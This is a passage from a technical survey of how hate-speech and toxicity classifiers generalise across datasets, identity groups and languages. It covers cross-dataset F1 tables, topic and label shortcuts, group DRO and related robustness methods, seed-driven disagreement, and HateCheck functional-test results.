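|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | **0.876** | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
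| Davidson | 0.693 | **0.935** | 0.916 | 0.685 |
| Founta | 0.605 | 0.756 | **0.934** | 0.745 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | **0.774** |

The worst result is for the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy, whose macro-F1 falls from 0.876 on its own test set to 0.530 on Davidson. Its accuracy on Davidson is 56%, whereas flagging every tweet as toxic would have scored 83%. (Swamy and colleagues give the toxic share of Davidson as 77%, but that figure leaves out the tweets labelled as hate speech.) These scores imply that the classifier missed about half of the toxic tweets and wrongly flagged about one in nine of the others, so most of its errors were missed abuse.

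The classifier trained on Davidson falls 25 points, from 0.935 on Davidson to 0.685 on OLID. Much of that drop occurs because OLID is a harder test. BERT trained on OLID scores only 0.774 on it, so training on the wrong dataset accounts for about 9 of the 25 points. Those 9 points still matter in practice because, by the same arithmetic as before, the Davidson classifier found about 44% of OLID's offensive tweets, compared with about 70% for the classifier trained on OLID.

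A classifier can also score higher on another dataset than on the one it was trained on, if the other dataset is easier. BERT trained on OLID scores 0.774 on OLID and 0.916 on Founta, whose abusive tweets seem to be easy to recognise. When Swamy and colleagues ran a classifier trained on OLID over the whole Founta dataset, it flagged 97% of the abusive tweets and only 9% of the normal ones.

Comparing scores within a column, where the test set stays the same, is therefore fairer than comparing them along a row. Within columns, training on a different dataset lowers the score by 2 to 41 points, 18 on average. The average is 27 points for pairs that include Waseem and Hovy and 9 points for the rest. Even 9 points is more than BERT's largest lead over the SVM. However, Swamy and colleagues tested only BERT across datasets, so their table doesn't show whether an SVM would have lost more points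 or fewer.

### Search terms and topics

Few randomly chosen tweets are abusive, so people who build these datasets search for terms likely to find abuse, and those terms affect what the tweets are about. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) report in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* that Waseem and Hovy's dataset includes many tweets about women in sport. Most of OLID appears to be about politics. Swamy and colleagues searched it and got only 55 hits for a list of sexist terms and 567 for a list of racist terms, so a classifier trained on OLID has few chances to learn about sexism.

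Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from the topics of harmless comments. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko analyzed about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them toxic. They sorted the comments into 20 topics with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together. Eleven topics, covering 54% of the comments, were about things like editing pages, deleting articles and citing sources. These topics contained 58% of the non-toxic comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier could lower its training loss by treating talk about editing as a sign that a comment is harmless, but that sign is of little use on Twitter, where people rarely discuss Wikipedia edits.

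When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT only on comments from those eleven topics, it caught more of the offensive tweets than when they trained it on other topics, but it also wrongly flagged many more normal tweets. This is probably because almost any tweet, abusive or not, looks unlike a discussion of page edits.

They then trained BERT on all the Wikipedia comments except the non-toxic ones about these topics, and tested it on tweets from Founta and from Waseem and Hovy. The table shows the share of each kind of tweet that BERT classified correctly.

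| Tweets | Trained on all Wikipedia comments | Without non-toxic comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% |

Every figure improved, even though the classifier was trained on far fewer comments. Macro-F1 on held-out Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89, so a held-out test would not have revealed the benefit. The change of topics explains the improvement better than the higher share of toxic comments left after removing non-toxic ones. A higher share makes a classifier more likely to flag any text, which should have lowered the accuracy on normal tweets, but that accuracy rose slightly.

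Removing all the comments on Wikipedia topics, including the toxic ones, gave smaller gains, and accuracy on racist tweets fell to 32%. Removing only the non-toxic ones worked better, but the classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Topic seems to explain only a small part of the failure on these tweets.

Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of toxic tweets produce classifiers that generalise better. Their main example was Davidson, which is the best of the other three datasets to train on when testing on Waseem and Hovy. With only four datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of the toxic share from that of their other differences. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko varied the share within one source, Wikipedia comments. When they trained BERT on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, it caught more offensive tweets but wrongly flagged more normal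 ones, leaving macro-F1 almost unchanged (0.896, compared with 0.899 for the original mix). Enlarging a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments also made no difference.

### Labels with different meanings

The large differences between rows in the last table suggest that how a label is defined matters more than the topic. The Wikipedia annotators looked for comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. Founta's "abusive" label is similar, covering strongly rude or hurtful language, and BERT recognised 94% of those tweets. Waseem and Hovy's labels also cover tweets that unfairly criticise a minority or defend sexism, which a person can do politely. These differences are not visible in the overall macro-F1 of 0.90 because abusive tweets make up almost three-quarters of the toxic tweets in the test.

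BERT transferred best to open swearing. In the most explicitly abusive topic, it correctly classified at least 99% of the offensive tweets, whichever offensive label they had, but only 26% of the few harmless ones. So BERT is partly reacting to rude words, which works well on a new dataset when its definition of toxicity is also mostly about rude words.

Merging labels into toxic and non-toxic can also create contradictions between datasets. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, "neither" means neither racist nor sexist. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko left that class out of their test because it includes other kinds of abuse, but Swamy and colleagues counted it as non-toxic. A classifier trained on those labels learns to label ordinary insults non-toxic, while Davidson's annotators would have called them offensive. This probably explains much of the fall to 0.530, since the classifier missed half of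 Davidson's toxic tweets. This is concept shift, which a better language model can't resolve unless it is given the definition that applies.

Some labels are doubtful even under their own dataset's definition. Swamy and colleagues report an earlier finding about 2,161 tweets in African American English in the Davidson dataset. Annotators labelled these tweets offensive or hateful when they contained the n-word, although the writers were using it informally to signal group membership. Reproducing those labels raises a classifier's score on Davidson but leads to more mistakes on other data.

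### The same authors in training and test data

A random split can also put tweets by one person in both the training and test data. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found an extreme example in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets, and the other wrote 40% of the sexist ones. A classifier could score well by recognising these two users' favourite subjects and phrases.

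Arango and colleagues examined two published systems built on LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, which had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. Both scores were partly due to experimental mistakes. One study trained its word vectors on all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set. The other study enlarged the rare classes by repeating tweets before splitting the data, so copies of a training tweet could appear in the test set. Without these mistakes, both systems scored below 80%. They scored below 50% on other Twitter datasets and below 44% on tweets by users absent from the training data.

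That last test used the same dataset and the same labelling rules, so differences between annotators can't explain the drop. Moving a prolific author into the test set also removes many hateful tweets from training, which may explain part of it. Arango and colleagues also added tweets from the Davidson dataset and limited how many could come from any one user, which improved performance on other data.

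These systems were not BERT, but the flaw is in the data and would raise any classifier's score. It probably raised BERT's score of 0.876 on Waseem and Hovy, which would make the fall on other datasets look larger than it is. The effect on Swamy and colleagues' version is uncertain because nearly all the racist tweets were missing by then.

### Whether a high held-out score or pre-training helps

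The largest study of what predicts a classifier's performance on a new dataset covers 1,698 classifiers. In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) trained BERT, the more compact ALBERT, SVMs and fastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors, using nine public English datasets with standardised labels. They then used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to find which properties of a classifier and its datasets best predicted its score on new data.

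Fortuna and colleagues found that a classifier needs to do well on its own dataset to do well on another, but that a high held-out score was not enough. The categories in the training and test data were equally important, as was the share of words in the new dataset that were missing from the old one. The Waseem and Hovy classifier, for example, scored 0.876 on its own dataset but no higher than 0.60 on any other. They also found that "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" worked better as training categories than "hate speech". These broader categories include many open insults, which other datasets usually count too.

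There is also good evidence that pre-training reduces the accuracy lost when test data differ from training data. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT, RoBERTa and related models with older ones on seven datasets. In one test, models learned to classify long film reviews by ordinary viewers as positive or negative, then classified short remarks by critics. Accuracy fell from 89.9% on the viewers' reviews to 63.7% on the critics' remarks for an LSTM, from 91.0% to 83.0% for a CNN, from 91.8% to 87.6% for BERT-base, and from 94.3% to 91.0% for RoBERTa. The models scored similarly on held-out viewers' reviews, so those scores did not show most of RoBERTa's advantage on the critics' remarks.

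The advantage varied between tests. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the critics' remarks and tested on the longer reviews, BERT-base and the CNN both lost about 4 points. Larger versions of BERT were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT-large, perhaps because its pre-training data was larger and more varied.

Their seven collections cover reviews, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and whether one sentence follows from another, but not toxicity. In these tasks the labels keep roughly the same meaning in the new data, so a positive review is positive whether a critic or a viewer wrote it. The results therefore give some reason to expect BERT to handle new topics and writing styles in toxic comments better than an SVM, but they don't suggest the same for a new definition of toxicity. Swamy and colleagues' table shows that BERT can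 lose 41 points when the definition changes along with the topics and writing styles.

A more modest use of pre-trained models is to flag unfamiliar text for a person to check. Hendrycks and colleagues treated a model's low confidence as a warning that a text was unlike its training data. The familiar texts were film reviews, and the unfamiliar ones included newsgroup posts and image captions. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, BERT-base wrongly flagged 33% of the familiar ones, compared with 88% for a model based on word counts. Comments from another website would be much harder to distinguish from the comments a classifier was trained on.

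### Pooled and synthetic training data

The obvious remedy is to train on several datasets at once. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, fine-tuned language models on different hate speech datasets and found that some were much better training data than others, and that combining datasets helped. Pooling datasets covers more topics and authors, but it can't by itself reconcile contradictory labels. It also makes testing harder, because a random part of the pool comes from the same datasets as the training data, so testing on it doesn't measure performance on a new dataset.

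Instead of training a classifier, website owners can use a publicly available model, whose training data someone else has chosen. Dmonte, Arya and colleagues (2024) describe this approach in *Towards Generalized Offensive Language Identification*. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested several such models on four hate speech benchmarks. Among the ready-made encoders, a RoBERTa model trained on thirteen pooled English datasets had the highest average F1, at 78.5%. It scored 90.8% on Davidson but only 68.8% on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media posts. These scores aren't comparable with those of Swamy and colleagues because Zhang and colleagues had removed Davidson's "offensive" tweets. The training data may also have included some of the benchmark posts, which would inflate the model's scores.

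Zhang and colleagues tried to improve coverage by using language models to write the training data. They collected 457,000 personas, or descriptions of imaginary speakers, many of them inferred from hateful posts on the message board 4chan. They picked 2,285 varied personas and used eight language models to write short monologues in which each persona talked about each of 34 identity groups. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automatic judges labelled it so. The final training set had 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for each group.

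Further fine-tuning on this set raised the average F1 of four existing encoders by 0.5 to 4.3 points. That average covers three benchmarks written by people and one written by language models. Results differed greatly between the two kinds, so the table shows them separately.

| Existing classifier | Change on the machine-written benchmark | Average change on the three human-written ones |
|---|---|---|
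| Detoxify, BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify, RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on examples written to fool classifiers | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on thirteen pooled datasets | +4.4 | −0.8 |

Most of the gain is on text that resembles the new training data. Language models wrote both, and both cover the same number of identity groups. On human-written posts, the synthetic data helped the Detoxify models somewhat but had no average effect on the two encoders with more varied training. The classifier trained on pooled datasets lost 6.2 points on the Davidson dataset.

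Zhang and colleagues also tested whether wider coverage helps when the amount of data stays the same. With 10,000 texts from one language model, increasing the number of identity groups from five to 34 raised the average F1 of DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder, from 72.4% to 74.7%. Keeping five groups and using eight language models gave 76.4%. However, 20,000 texts about ten groups, also from eight models, gave only 74.3%. Variety seems to help, but too inconsistently to predict the gain from adding another group.

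Large language models given only a written instruction, with no fine-tuning on any of these datasets, also scored unevenly. Llama-3.1-70B had the best average, 81.1%, but ranged from 89.1% on the machine-written benchmark to 72.3% on Measuring Hate Speech. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% and 65.8% on the same two. Fine-tuning on the wrong dataset can't explain these gaps, so differences in the benchmarks' labels and difficulty are a more likely cause. Those differences would also limit a fine-tuned BERT.

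### Training on other languages

Pooling training data across languages shows more clearly that extra data can do harm. In *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), Bokaei, Magdy and Webber fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a text-generating model much larger than BERT, on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested each model on all 14. Macro-F1 was between 75% and 96% when a model was tested on the language it was trained on. A model trained on English scored 78% on French, but one trained on Chinese scored 38% on Arabic, barely better than giving every post the same label.

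Bokaei and colleagues then trained a single model on all the languages together. Scores rose by 2 to 5 points for seven languages, including English, Spanish and German. They fell for the other seven, by 16 points for Persian and Malay, 13 for Bengali and 12 for Hindi. Persian and Malay had little training data, so the larger datasets may have outweighed theirs. Dataset size is less likely to explain the drop for Bengali, which had about as much data as English. Training on equal amounts of data from every language reduced most of the losses but did not remove them. Persian still lost 13 points and Malay 15.

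Combining only languages that had transferred well to one another worked better. One such group was Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, and another was English, French, Spanish and German. Scores rose for 12 of the 14 languages and fell for none, with an average gain of about 3 points. These gains may be slightly overstated because Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups using scores on the same test sets. They found similar patterns with two smaller models from Google's Gemma family, but did not test BERT or RoBERTa.

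Similarity between languages was the best predictor of transfer among the factors measured, but its rank correlation of 0.46 leaves much of the variation unexplained. A reading of individual posts showed that open slurs and threats often transferred even between distant languages, while sarcasm and historical allusions usually did not.

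## CivilComments-WILDS: errors on comments that mention identity groups

A classifier can also do badly on rare kinds of comments from the same website as its training data. CivilComments-WILDS, one of the ten datasets in the WILDS benchmark, tests for this with comments that mention particular identity groups.

### Sixteen groups of comments

Koh and colleagues built the benchmark from about 450,000 Civil Comments posts that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. It covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The training set has 269,038 comments and the test set has 133,782. All comments on the same article go into the same set, so a classifier can't benefit from having seen other comments on that article during training.

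Each identity gives two groups of test comments, a toxic one and a non-toxic one, which makes 16. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them:

$$\min_{a,\,y} P(\hat{y} = y \mid a, y)$$

Here $a$ is the identity mentioned, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{y}$ the classifier's prediction. The groups overlap, so the harmless comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" belongs to two of them. Comments that mention no identity are not in any group. The writer's identity does not affect the grouping.

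An invented example with 1,000 comments and one identity shows how little the average reveals:

| Comments | Number | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, mention Muslims | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Toxic, mention Muslims | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Other non-toxic | 890 | 872 | 98% |
| Other toxic | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 955 | 95.5% |

The classifier wrongly flags 12 of the 30 harmless comments that mention Muslims, so its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Correcting all 12 would raise its average accuracy by only 1.2 points. If harmless and toxic comments were counted together, accuracy on comments that mention Muslims would be 68%, and nobody could tell from that figure whether the classifier was flagging too many of them or too few.

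### How a group's name becomes evidence of toxicity

The false alarms in this example are typical of a classifier that uses a group's name as a sign of toxicity. People who attack a group usually name it, so the name appears more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. In the benchmark's test set, 32% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. The training set has similar proportions.

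Cross-entropy loss then rewards a classifier for using the name. Suppose that 30% of the training comments that name a group are toxic, compared with 10% of the rest, and that the classifier adds a weight $w$ to its raw score whenever the name appears. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is the sum of $p_i - y_i$ over the comments that name the group, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of toxicity and $y_i$ is the label. This sum is negative while the average prediction for those comments is below 30%, so training keeps raising $w$. If nothing else in the comments accounts for the higher rate, $w$ settles at

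$$\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} - \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.35$$

which multiplies the odds of toxicity by 3.9.

The classifier adds the same weight to every comment that names the group, including harmless ones. If a comment's other words suggest a 30% chance of toxicity, the added weight raises its score to 62%, and the classifier flags it at a threshold of 0.5. BERT has no single weight for a word, but its layers can learn an equivalent, which lowers the loss in the same way. A classifier that could judge every comment from the rest of its text would gain nothing from the name, so relying on the name should cause the most errors where the rest of the text is hard to judge.

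Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that toxicity classifiers make this association. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found a similar problem with dialect. Annotators tended to mark harmless African American English as offensive, as in the Davidson dataset, and classifiers trained on their labels learned to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. CivilComments-WILDS can't be used to measure that bias because it records which groups a comment mentions but not the dialect it is written in.

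### What the standard classifier gets wrong

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%.

The classifier was less accurate on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones. It caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions, for example. Toxic comments are a small minority of the training data, so a classifier can keep its average loss low by rarely flagging anything. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, without using identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 36 points to about 21, so a good part of it came from the rarity of toxic comments rather than from the identity shortcut.

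The shortcut is easier to see in a classifier that flags more comments as toxic. The next table describes a DistilBERT model that Koh and colleagues trained to reduce its loss on whichever class, toxic or non-toxic, had the higher loss. Its average accuracy was 90.2%. The shares of toxic comments are calculated from the group sizes they report.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
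|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments that mention a group are toxic, the more often the classifier flags the harmless ones. Only "male" and "other religions" break this order. The shortcut would produce this pattern. The classifier also misses toxic comments most often when they mention Christians, the group with the lowest share of toxic comments.

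Another possible explanation is that harmless comments about race or sexuality are harder to judge, for people as well as for classifiers. Koh and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree more about some groups than others. One could check this by training a classifier only on comments about one group and seeing how well it does, but comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, which is too few. Both explanations are probably partly right.

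Whatever the cause, the errors would matter on a website with a different mix of comments. On a site where every comment mentioned LGBTQ people, with toxic and harmless comments in the benchmark's proportions, this classifier's accuracy would be about 75%, and 46% of the comments it flagged would be harmless.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that does worse still. Its accuracy was 60.1% on non-toxic comments that mention Muslims and 44.0% on those that mention Black people, so it flagged more than half of the second group as toxic.

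### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Standard training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $g$ for a group and $\ell$ for the loss on one comment. During training, the method gives each group a weight and increases it when that group's loss is high, so the groups with the highest losses have the largest effect on the next update.

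Suppose one group has 95% of the comments and an average loss of 0.1, and another has 5% and an average loss of 1.0. The overall average is 0.145. Changing the two losses to 0.2 and 0.5 would raise the average to 0.215, so this change would be worse under standard training, which minimizes the average. It would be better under group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss, because that loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 even though the larger group's loss would double.

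Koh and colleagues got their best group DRO result, a worst-group accuracy of 70.0%, with four groups defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people. Average accuracy was 89.9%, 2.3 points lower than with standard training. The error rate rose from 7.8% to 10.1%, which is about 30% more mistakes overall.

The identity labels probably did not help. Sampling the two classes equally had already given 69.2%, and the 0.8-point difference is smaller than group DRO's standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. Accuracy improved slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some other groups, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people. Koh and colleagues also tried 512 groups, one for every combination of the label and the eight identities, and got similar results.

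### Gradient matching and the best recent results

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, tried to make training favour features that work in every group. A gradient shows which change to the classifier's weights would affect the loss most. For two groups with gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$, their objective is

$$L = L_{\text{average}} - \gamma\, G_1 \cdot G_2$$

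where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. If $G_1 \cdot G_2$ is positive, a small step that lowers the loss in one group also lowers it in the other. Learning that "moron" is an insult should help everywhere. Learning that "Muslim" signals toxicity helps on toxic comments that mention Muslims and hurts on harmless ones, so those two groups pull the weights in opposite directions and the product falls.

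Computing this objective directly is slow because it requires second derivatives, so Shi and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Fish. Fish copies the classifier, updates the copy on a batch from each group in turn, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. It had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, against 69.1% for group DRO in the same comparison. Part of the gain may come from taking a batch from every group, which by itself gives small groups more influence than they have in standard training.

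Five years later, the best scores are about the same. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods on this benchmark. The table shows six of them.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | nowhere | 92.1% | 58.6% |
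| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| LISA (blends examples from different groups) | training and validation | 89.2% | 72.6% |
| JTT (trains again with more weight on its mistakes) | validation | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| GIC (infers the groups first) | validation | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| LEIA (corrects the output scores) | validation | 90.9% | 72.9% |

LEIA has the highest worst-group accuracy of the twelve, 0.1 points above Fish. It is modestly better than group DRO, partly because it loses only 1.2 points of average accuracy, about half as much as group DRO, and needs no group labels for the training comments. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, because the smallest of the 16 groups has 520 test comments, and an accuracy near 73% on that many comments has a standard error of about 2 points.

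*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure, 74.0%. Its method averages the vectors of the comments in each group. The difference between the averages for, say, harmless comments about Muslims and harmless comments about Christians reflects identity and not toxicity, so the method penalises the output layer for relying on it. The method also rewards the layer for relying on the difference between toxic and harmless comments about the same identity group.

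Park and colleagues used a smaller version of the data, with 148,304 training comments, on which average accuracy was also lower, so their 74.0% isn't comparable with the scores in the table. Within their study, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with standard training and 73.3% with plain resampling, an old correction for rare classes. The new method's lead over resampling is 0.7 points, which is less than the method's standard deviation of 1.0. Its average accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 85.4% for standard training.

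None of these methods closes the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which is still 18 points for LEIA.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Most collections of comments don't have identity labels, which take a lot of work to produce. Some methods instead try to use a classifier's mistakes to find the comments that ordinary training neglects. One of them, JTT, trains a classifier normally, then trains a second on data in which the comments the first misclassified appear more often. Its worst-group accuracy of 69.3% matches group DRO's.

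That score still depends on group labels, though. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, note that JTT and similar methods use them on the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without any group labels, JTT and a related method, AFR, did substantially worse than standard training on the worst group in a collection of heart patients' records.

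Gourabathina and colleagues developed LEIA, which they now call MARLA, partly for this situation. It starts from an ordinary classifier and a set of labelled examples the classifier has not seen. Each example gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so confident mistakes count most. The method then finds the few directions in which the vectors of the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a small correction to the output scores along those directions only. When they chose its settings by accuracy on the worse class instead of the worst group, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets of images, text and medical records, and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two.

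Applying group DRO to only some groups can harm a group left out. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one whose omission means that either standard training already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for those groups does worse than standard training on the omitted one. The proof doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers, but the experiment by Koh and colleagues looks like a practical example of such harm. When they singled out comments about Black people, they lost accuracy on harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

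CivilComments-WILDS has an incomplete list of identity groups. Koh and colleagues left out mentions of mental illness, merged Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities into "other religions", and merged transgender, bisexual and gay identities into "LGBTQ", because each had too few comments to measure accuracy reliably. A classifier could do badly on comments that mention transgender people without any visible effect on its worst-group accuracy.

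Methods that concentrate on mistakes also do worse when labels are wrong, because a mislabelled comment looks like a hard one. Jo and colleagues tested this on bird photographs. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. The accuracy of their own method, POTER, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set, fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. Without added errors, POTER scored 71.0% on CivilComments-WILDS. Toxicity labels are majority votes on a question people often disagree about, so resistance to doubtful labels may matter more in practice than a point or two of worst-group accuracy.

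### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Koh and colleagues trained the standard DistilBERT classifier five times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy but 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy. Classifiers with nearly the same average accuracy can therefore classify particular comments quite differently.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often this happens to individual texts. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model 40 times on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about identity groups, many of them hateful without using slurs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They discarded the five weakest models, and the other 35 had accuracies between 83.4% and 86.8%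 on held-out ToxiGen texts. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base 20 times on 100,000 Jigsaw comments and kept 16 of those models.

They then ran both sets of models on test texts from ToxiGen and three other datasets. At least two of the 35 ToxiGen models disagreed on 34.2% of the texts, and at least two of the 16 Jigsaw models disagreed on 23.9%. Adding more models can only raise these shares, because a text counts if even one model labels it differently from the rest. For a website that replaces one model with another, the average disagreement between two models is more relevant. That average was 8.3% for the ToxiGen models and 6.9% for the Jigsaw models, so about one decision in 12 or one in 14 would change.

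The two measures together show how lopsided the disagreements were. If a share $a$ of the models flags a text, two models picked at random disagree about it with probability roughly $2a(1-a)$. For the ToxiGen models, this probability averages 8.3 / 34.2, or 24%, over the disputed texts, which corresponds to a split of about 14% to 86%. A majority vote among several models should therefore label most disputed texts the same way each time, but it requires running all of them.

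Ordinary comments would probably produce less disagreement, because Gomez and colleagues deliberately chose difficult datasets. But models disagreed even on texts from a familiar source: at least two of the ToxiGen models disagreed on 28.6% of held-out ToxiGen texts. Disagreement was more common on texts that had divided human annotators, but it also occurred on some that every annotator had labelled the same way.

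Results were least stable for racist text and text aimed at LGBTQ people. The ToxiGen models disagreed on about 35% of the texts that targeted LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of those that targeted women or men. The Jigsaw models disagreed on racist texts at more than twice the rate for sexist ones. These figures group texts by the people they target, not by who wrote them. The random seed therefore has more effect on whether a moderation system removes an attack on a gay or Black person than on whether it removes an attack on a woman.

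## HateCheck and Dynabench: examples written to expose or fool classifiers

Worst-group accuracy can show that a classifier does badly on comments that mention Muslims, but not which kinds of sentence cause the errors, because real comments differ in many ways at once. Some researchers therefore use comments written for testing. HateCheck is a fixed set of short sentences, each testing one ability. On Dynabench, an online platform, people type posts into a live classifier to try to fool it, and researchers then retrain it on those posts.

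### Writing and checking the HateCheck sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) began *HateCheck* with a list of 59 functions, meaning kinds of sentence that a classifier should handle correctly. The list came from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. The interviewees' most common concern was that moderation systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful post in order to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues kept 29 functions that they could test with a single English sentence and an undisputed label. They left out jokes, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

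Eighteen of the functions are ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and comparisons to animals. The other eleven are harmless but share words with hateful sentences. They include friendly mentions of a group, slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and denials such as "No ___ deserves to die".

Most of the sentences come from templates like this one. Röttger and colleagues filled the blank with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They generated 3,495 sentences from templates and wrote another 406 individually. The sentences average nine words.

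Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, five per sentence. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 sentences and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful.

### Results for BERT and two commercial systems

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT-base model on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets. They merged every label other than "hateful" into "not hateful". Hateful tweets made up 5.8% of the Davidson data and 5.0% of the Founta data. On held-out tweets, the Davidson model scored a macro-F1 of 0.708 and the Founta model scored 0.703. They also tested Jigsaw's comment-scoring service Perspective and Two Hat's moderation product SiftNinja.

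The BERT models labelled 63.2% and 60.2% of the HateCheck sentences correctly. Labelling every sentence hateful would have been correct for 68.8%. Both models' macro-F1, calculated from their accuracy on each class, is about 0.56, roughly 15 points below their held-out scores. Perspective labelled 76.6% of the sentences correctly and SiftNinja 33.2%.

The table gives accuracy on some of the functions, in per cent.

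| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike ("I hate ___") | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Direct threat | hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Slur used as an insult | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Swearing at nobody | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
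| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Friendly mention ("I love ___") | harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Denial ("No ___ deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Abuse of one person, no group named | harmless | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja did well on most harmless sentences only because it flagged very little. It caught 9% of the hateful ones. Perspective was the most accurate system overall but did worse than either BERT model on denials and quoted hate.

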